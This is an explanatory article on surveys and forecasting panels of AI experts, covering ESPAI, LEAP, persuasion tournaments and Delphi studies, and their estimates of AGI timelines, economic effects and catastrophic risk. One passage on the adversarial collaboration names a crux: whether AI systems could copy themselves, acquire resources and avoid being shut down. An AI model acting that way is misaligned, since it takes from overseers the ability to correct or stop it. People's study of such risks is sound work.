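Some skeptics refuse to answer on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 other nonrespondents to answer. Three did, and all three expected human-level machines sooner than their group's average. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined ESPAI a link to explain why. Twelve did. Two of them expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and they wanted to prevent this. People with such objections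 are probably less worried about extinction than most researchers, so their absence would make the field look more worried than it is. Both follow-ups are far too small to show how nonrespondents' views differ from respondents'.

Lilly proposed a better test, inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying $100 to each one who answered. If 30 percent answered, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 needed to pay all the 2023 respondents. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". In the FAQ, though, she lists paying some people much more than $50 among the ways to estimate the remaining bias.

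### Which groups of researchers disagree?

Nonresponse matters less if different kinds of researchers give similar answers, and on the risk of extinction many of them do.

| Groups compared | Measure (ESPAI 2023) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University and industry | Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% and 5% |
| Studied in Asia; in North America or Europe | Median chance of extinction or similar | 10% and 5% |
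| Much and little earlier thought about AI's social impacts | Median chance of extinction or similar | 9% and 5% |
| Over 10,000 citations; all respondents | Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 5% | 56% and 58% |
| Over 20 years in the field; all respondents | Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 5% | 48% and 58% |

Another objection is that a list of conference authors includes many students. The typical respondent had spent only five years in their area of AI. But among those who began a doctorate by 2018, most of whom would have finished by the time of the survey, 59 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, almost the same share as in the full sample. Only researchers with long experience in the field seem somewhat less concerned. Neither experience nor citations made a significant difference to the predicted date of HLMI, though each group in that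 comparison had only 36 to 65 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

Answers differed most by region and by how much respondents had already thought about the issue. The regional gap runs against the main criticism, since researchers from Asia were more worried and less likely to respond. The gap by earlier thought is harder to interpret, because thinking about a risk may lead people to take it more seriously, or people who are already worried may think about it more. A second table in the paper by Grace and colleagues shows a far wider gap. In that table, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 38 percent for the whole sample, because both could be right only if almost nobody between those two groups was that concerned.

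These differences are small compared with those that appear when a survey draws on a different kind of group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for a similar question in ESPAI. The audience answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and included other kinds of people. Still, much of the roughly tenfold gap probably comes from who decides to attend such an event.

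Employees of the leading AI companies may also differ from the typical conference author. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Because the comparison group was the public, this result doesn't show how far the staff differ from academic researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) compares academics with company researchers more directly, using interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading laboratories.

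Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure that divide, and ESPAI can't rule it out. Its "industry" group includes respondents from any company, and its sample excludes people whose employers don't let them publish. The equal medians for universities and industry are therefore weak evidence of what the few thousand people who build the most capable systems think.

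## What do repeated panels and structured discussion add?

A survey that people answer only once can show that experts disagree, but it reveals little about why. ESPAI draws new respondents each round, so its results can't show which researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2023. Most answers are numbers without reasons, and a respondent who expects human-level machines by 2030 never has to reply to one who expects them in 2100. Some researchers have therefore surveyed the same people repeatedly, and others have had people with opposing forecasts debate each other.

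### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its standing panel, LEAP, in June 2025 and has surveyed its members roughly once a month since. Open Philanthropy, which also helped fund ESPAI, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 to create the panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The first three monthly surveys, or "waves", included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

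The institute wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It chose computer scientists for their citations or top-rated conference papers, and economists mostly for their work on AI and technology. It chose industry staff for helping to build leading models or working at well-funded AI companies, and policy specialists from the research staff of influential organizations. The group is more senior than ESPAI's conference authors, and its computer scientists have a median of 7,100 citations.

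Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists for the four groups, 280, or 7 percent, completed a survey. The other panelists seem to have come through recommendations and a magazine's list of influential people in AI. Industry staff had the lowest completion rate, at 3.5 percent. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes, made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered.

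Murphy and colleagues corrected for these gaps by raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts how much each person's answers count until the respondents match the invitees on several traits. The main results barely changed. Raking is more than ESPAI has done about nonresponse, but it uses the few laboratory employees who answered to represent many who didn't.

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2 percent in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They were much easier to recruit than the experts, as the institute invited only 67 to get these 60. They built their record mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, so it isn't clear that their accuracy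 carries over to AI. Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts had.

Each wave has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. The institute can also award them prizes for accuracy because it specifies in advance how it will decide each question and which source it will use.

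The prizes depend on a proper scoring rule, which means people do best on average by stating what they really believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90 percent or 50 percent raises the expected score to 0.25, so exaggerating and hedging both lower the expected prize. However, nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether the panelists who do best on near-term questions also share a view of the long run.

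Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, which can show why they disagree as well as by how much. The experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words in the first three waves, and the Forecasting Research Institute pays prizes for the best explanations. Panelists sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. In the ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected this soon took Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. Those who expected it later argued that such voluntary restraint makes government action unnecessary.

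### Uncertainty and disagreement

LEAP can separate what ESPAI's averaged curves mix, each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people, because panelists usually give three numbers for a quantity: a median, a value they think has a 25 percent chance of being too high, and one with a 25 percent chance of being too low. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each panelist's numbers, pool the distributions and split the total variance with a standard formula:

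total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10 percent of working hours and another expects 30 percent, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average individual variance is 10² = 100. The two means are each 10 points from their midpoint of 20, so the variance between the experts is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the experts' individual uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

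LEAP's real forecasts split almost as evenly. Across all the questions of this kind in the first three waves, 49 percent of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51 percent from disagreement between them. If the experts came to share the same central forecasts but remained just as unsure individually, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would shrink by only about 30 percent.

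The balance between individual uncertainty and disagreement varies with the question and the horizon. For the share of American working hours that generative AI assists, individual uncertainty made up 65 percent of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but 53 percent in those for 2030. Experts were less sure about the later year, and their disagreement grew even faster than their uncertainty. The split also depends on the assumed shape of each person's probability distribution and on how accurately panelists judge their own uncertainty. If they are overconfident, their ranges are too narrow, and individual uncertainty should account for more than 49 percent of the variance.

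Experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. The institute compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, or 7.8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that company employees are systematically more optimistic than academics. The evidence is weaker for the people who build the most capable systems, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

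### Following the same people

The eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. Panelists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both surveys. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level in nine months, but about a quarter of all participants moved by more than a full level, 15 percent up and 11 percent down. Two separate samples would have shown the small rise in the average but not how many people had changed their answers in each direction.

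Panels can become less representative over time. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, but only 4 percent between the second and third. If the people who leave think differently from those who stay, the matched comparison describes only those who stay. Those who stay also spend hours every month thinking about AI forecasts and can compare their answers with everyone else's, so over the years they may become less like the experts they are supposed to represent.

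### The question about three scenarios

The institute misreported the results of one question in LEAP's first wave. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, which treated a predicted share of panelists as a probability.

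The average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23 percent chance. Suppose one panelist sees a 23 percent chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will recognize it, and otherwise expects nobody to choose that scenario. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but thinks 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both should answer 23 percent, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible. Readers of the report raised this objection in November 2025, and by early December the institute had changed the text to describe the figure as an expected share of panelists.

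Correcting the report did not fix the data. The question came with several pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster said afterward that he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave ordinary probabilities while others predicted votes, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. The scenarios were also hard to interpret. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, but one critic thought even that one was far too ambitious for 2030, because it included household robots that load dishwashers and AI that could do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs.

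The institute chose this unusual design because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. But the question is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other respondents will say, so it measures beliefs about the panel as well as about AI. The institute could also have asked panelists for the probability of each scenario, even without a prize, which would have taken them a minute and shown what they thought themselves.

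In later waves, the Forecasting Research Institute has avoided the difficulty by using the scenarios as assumptions. In the tenth wave, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists forecast the same outcomes twice, once assuming slow progress and once assuming rapid progress. Comparing their forecasts can show whether people who disagree about how fast AI will advance also disagree about its effects.

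Short summaries of the panel's results continue to cause disputes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's post on the fifth wave differed greatly from the full report on when AI would outperform superforecasters. Good Judgment earns its money from superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone using a LEAP result should still check the wording of the question first.

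### When does the panel expect general AI?

The eighth wave included LEAP's most direct question about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

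The median expert answered 80 percent and 2050, and gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also answered 80 percent but gave a slightly earlier date, 2047. In the first three waves, superforecasters had expected slightly less progress than experts.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never reaches such agreement this century. Including it gives a probability of about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, by 2050 and about 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 percent between those years. These figures are approximate, since the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

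In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave 2047 as their date for HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Three years later, LEAP's experts gave a date after 2047 for what looks like an easier target. They may be more cautious, but their date could also allow for the years a panel majority might take to agree that AGI has arrived. A footnote to the institute's summary adds to the doubt because it defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

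### The persuasion tournament

LEAP's panelists can see one another's results, but they don't have to debate them. The Forecasting Research Institute had designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament around debate. From June to October, 169 people forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, reverses these numbers, but its tables include AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80.

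The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organizers formed new teams that mixed the two groups, and finally each team read and responded to another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. Prizes went to accurate forecasters and to those whose explanations made other people's forecasts more accurate.

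Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100, the institute rewarded answers to the long-run questions by reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. Within both groups, high scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. It is unclear whether this means that better forecasters worry less. Superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, and the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

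Months of discussion and cash prizes for persuasion changed few minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

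Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive seems to explain only a modest part of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. A survey after the tournament asked for the risk of extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Among the people who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, so the experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. This is only a rough test, because the two questions defined extinction differently and fewer than 25 experts answered.

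### The adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their dispute. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and discussing the arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

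The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly the world can change, and the groups were much closer on the very long run. When asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median probability of 40 percent and the skeptics gave 30 percent.

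The result makes it unlikely that the two sides disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. But it doesn't show that ordinary researchers are equally hard to persuade, because the institute picked people from opposite ends of the debate.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, an older technique, does tend to bring opinions together. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to gather expert judgments without a meeting, where senior or talkative people can dominate. Participants answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organizers then send everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons for unusual ones, and participants answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

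In an early RAND experiment with the Delphi method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers differed by a factor of a hundred at first and about two by the end. Researchers at MIT have since used the method to study the risks of AI, with 272 experts. A meeting of that many people would be impractical. Anonymity also lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without repercussions.

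Convergence between rounds is hard to interpret. Suppose five people put a risk at 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 percent, learn that the median is 30, and then answer 20, 25, 30, 45 and 60. The median hasn't moved, but the range has halved. If the person who said 90 percent was persuaded by a good argument, the group has learned something. But they may have moved only because they felt uncomfortable so far from everyone else, which would make the group look more certain without teaching it anything. Anonymity removes the pressure to protect one's reputation, but people can still be drawn toward a published median. A Delphi study is therefore most informative when it reports both the first and last rounds of answers and explains why people changed theirs.

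### Committees that write an agreed text

Governments and universities more often appoint a committee to write a report. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel every few years to assess the field. Its reports appeared in 2016 and 2021, and its latest panel dates from November 2026. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is a larger project. About a hundred experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025, and a panel of nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advised them.

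Committees can read the research, judge which studies are sound, define their terms and explain how a danger might arise. Panels of forecasters can't do this in the time they are given, since a LEAP panelist answers six questions in under an hour. A minister who wants to understand AI-assisted cyberattacks will therefore learn more from a good chapter in a committee's report than from a panel's median forecast.

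Like an open letter, though, an agreed text is a weak measure of opinion because people with different views can endorse the same wording. The AI100 panel of 2016 found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Members could have agreed to that whether they put the chance of disaster within twenty years at one in a million or at 5 percent. An organizer or a government also usually chooses a committee's members, so even a unanimous committee can't show what share of the field would agree.

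The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements openly, including the one over how fast capabilities will advance. But readers who learn that some experts expect a development within years and others within decades can't tell whether the first group is half the field or a tenth of it. The UN's climate panel partly addresses this problem by giving its words numerical meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. An AI committee could go further with little effort by having each member privately write down probabilities before drafting starts, then printing the full spread next to the agreed sentence.

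## What do experts expect AI to do to society?

The signatories of the 2015 letter forecast that AI's impact on society would grow, but they didn't say how large it would be, whether it would be good, or what anyone should do about it. Most experts expect a very large impact. A smaller majority expects it to be good on balance, and many of those people also see a real chance of disaster. Experts broadly agree that governments are unprepared, but they disagree about whether AI development should slow down.

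### How large will the impact be?

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, measures AI's expected impact using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century". Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10, the top of the scale. The scale measures only the size of an effect, so a technology that wiped out humanity and one that ended all disease could share a level.

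Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. A panelist's expected level is the average of these levels, weighted by their probabilities. For example, someone who gives 50 percent to level 7, 30 percent to level 8 and 20 percent to level 9 has an expected level of 7.7. The table shows the average expected levels for panelists who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

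| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

In 2026 the experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. These add up to a 70 percent chance of an impact at least comparable to electricity's. The superforecasters' total was almost 66 percent, and the gap between the two groups' average levels had halved since 2025. This forecast comes closer to a consensus than any other about AI's effects.

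Even so, experts agree only loosely. Only 53 percent considered level 8 the most likely outcome, up from 38 percent the year before. The average level also doesn't show how much the expected impact depends on extreme outcomes. The names of the levels rise by factors of ten, from a decade to a century to a millennium. If impact rose the same way, the 11 percent chance of level 10 would account for about 80 percent of the total impact that experts expect. Two people who both think AI will probably resemble electricity could then differ greatly in the impact they expect on average, if one gives level 10 a 2 percent chance and the other 20 percent.

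### Growth, jobs and wealth

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are modest. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 academic economists, along with employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, an ordinary rate for the United States. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The difference is still substantial, because an economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent growth and in 41 years at 1.7 percent.

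On average, the economists gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They still expected modest economic growth because companies adopt new technology slowly, the population is aging, infrastructure may run short, and earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to change the economy.

Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. In that case, the economists expected large changes, all of which have historical parallels.

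| Measure | Economists' forecast for 2050 after rapid progress | Comparable period in US history |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 3.5% | The years after the Second World War |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 55%, down from 62% now | Before women entered the workforce in large numbers |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 80% | Before the Second World War |

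The expert groups together expected slightly faster growth, around 4 percent. They attributed to AI about half of the fall in the labor force, or roughly 10 million jobs.

The published economic models that Karger and colleagues review differ much more than these medians do. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks AI can now affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably. In Anton Korinek's model of an economy with AGI, productivity can grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years.

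The economists' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with those of AI researchers. In ESPAI, the median researcher saw an even chance that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. If that happened around 2030, growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 would be surprisingly low. Slow adoption could explain such a rate in 2032, but it would explain it less well in 2050, twenty years after machines had overtaken people at most work. Neither group is expert in the whole question, though, and few AI researchers have studied how inventions spread through an economy. The ESPAI respondents were also judging whether an argument was likely to hold, not forecasting output.

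One might expect this kind of disagreement to fade as the pace of AI progress becomes clearer. Karger and colleagues could test that because they asked each person for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and for the economic outcome under each. If p is the probability of a scenario and g the growth expected in it, a consistent overall forecast is:

growth = p_slow × g_slow + p_moderate × g_moderate + p_rapid × g_rapid

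Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose two economists both expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress and 4 percent with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 40 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.8 percent. Now suppose both still expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress and give it a 25 percent chance, but one thinks it would bring growth of 2.5 percent and the other 10 percent. Their overall forecasts are then about 2.1 and 4.0 percent.

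Most of the surveyed experts' disagreement about AI's long-run economic effects would remain even if they all accepted that AI research was advancing steadily, or that it was about to accelerate. Their overall forecasts clustered fairly tightly around 2.5 percent growth, but the range was much wider when they had to assume rapid progress. The apparent agreement is therefore a poor guide to what they think very capable AI would do. Knowing which kind of expert made a forecast doesn't help much either, because views varied more within each group than between groups.

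### Good or bad on balance?

AI researchers taking ESPAI assign probabilities to five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these respondents, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome.

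About a third of all ESPAI respondents expected AI to turn out well but still saw at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. They made up more than half of the 58 percent of respondents who gave catastrophe at least that chance, which was the survey's most alarming result. News stories that divide researchers into optimists and doomsayers misdescribe them, because the same person can be both, for example by giving a 70 percent chance to good outcomes, 20 percent to neutral ones and 10 percent to extinction.

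Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told the magazine Scientific American that many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse. According to the magazine's article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, asking for the probability of extinction inherently promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. This worry is reasonable for the questions that name only extinction. It is less convincing for the question with five outcomes, which gives equal space to extremely good and extremely bad results. The median for the worst outcome on that question was also 5 percent.

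O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London got a different result with a survey that mentioned no dangers. They asked researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the team's conclusion that the survey suggests they are not.

The two surveys are more compatible than that suggests. Someone can put extinction at 5 percent and still name disinformation as the biggest worry, because disinformation is already happening. Researchers answered the open question with whatever was on their minds, whereas in ESPAI they judged a danger that the survey had named. ESPAI also found wide concern about nearer problems. More than half of its respondents thought that each of six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and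 growing inequality, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

### Experts and the public

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what AI would do to the United States and its people over the next twenty years.

| Expected effect | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the country overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
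| People become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Among experts, 58.3 percent expected people to get better at making difficult decisions. The public was split, with 36.9 percent expecting improvement and 39 percent expecting decline. But experts were as pessimistic as the public about relationships.

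The size of the gap between experts and the public depends on which members of the public are surveyed. In a similar comparison that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years, almost the same share as in LEAP. But only 17 percent of American adults did, compared with 42 percent of the public in LEAP. Public opinion is very unlikely to have improved that much in about a year, since other polls showed widespread unease. LEAP's public participants fill in long questionnaires about AI, and people willing to do that may like the technology more than most. The two surveys may also have offered different answer choices.

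Self-interest probably explains some of the experts' optimism, since many of them earn their living from AI and people who dislike a technology seldom choose to work on it. But superforecasters, most of whom have no such stake, were more positive than the experts.

### The chance of serious harm

In LEAP's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. If such an event happens, both groups gave a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031. For the experts, multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of about 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. Forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and errors that AI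 introduces into critical infrastructure.

The public's median was only 35 percent, so the group least hopeful about AI's overall effect was also the least likely to expect a major accident or attack. Superforecasters were the most hopeful and the most likely to expect one. These answers can be consistent, since fifty deaths is about the toll of one serious plane crash, and aviation has done a great deal of good despite many such crashes. Members of the public may also be thinking less about disasters than about jobs, schools and the internet getting worse. An estimate of risk can't substitute for an overall judgment of AI, or vice versa.

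Experts considered far larger catastrophes much less likely. The institute defined a global catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start, which today would be more than 800 million people. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause one under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
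|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert's estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both said that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether anything could kill a tenth of humanity without smaller disasters first prompting governments to act. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent.

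The same survey covered slower kinds of damage. In 2025, Americans reported cybercrime losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, mostly because deepfakes and personalized messages would make fraud easier. The experts also gave about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid.

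These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of AI progress. For instance, a world with rapid AI progress may also have fiercer competition between the United States and China, and a panelist who imagines that world may give a higher estimate of the risk for both reasons.

### Eighteen risks above 10 percent

Experts in MIT's Delphi study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave far higher estimates, assigning 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The participants included academics, staff of AI safety institutes, government policymakers, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies.

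To produce these estimates, the experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* spread their probability for each risk over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They considered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. They did this first for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards, and then with "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards. The safeguards lowered the estimates, but all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

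An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The published percentage doesn't show which of these very different harms the experts feared.

The definition of catastrophe probably explains much of the gap between MIT's results and LEAP's. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, perhaps much lower. But LEAP's experts gave only about a 16 percent chance, by 2031, to an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths. If the two panels agreed about deaths and money, most of MIT's catastrophes would have to be intangible,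 or the same few disasters would have to be counted under many of the 18 risks.

The two results may also differ for other reasons. LEAP's question covers a single event, whereas MIT's experts judged harm over five years, so losses that built up gradually might count. At the 2025 rate, reported American cybercrime losses alone would pass $100 billion in five years, though AI causes only part of them. MIT also reports means, while LEAP reports medians, and much of MIT's panel works on AI risk for a living.

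Figures from other surveys differ in just as many ways.

| Survey | What has to happen | Deadline | Assumption | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| MIT, 2026 | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or a vast intangible harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% |
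| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | None | 5% |

Two of these rows give roughly 10 percent for events whose death tolls differ by a factor of 800. No simple calculation makes the rows comparable. If the risk stayed constant, MIT's 10 percent over five years would become 79 percent over the 75 years to 2100, but hardly anyone believes it will, because safeguards, capabilities and the number of AI systems will all change. ESPAI's 5 percent includes outcomes in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control of its future, so it can't be subtracted from an estimate of deaths. Comparisons are safe only within one survey, where the event and the respondents stay the same, as with LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios.

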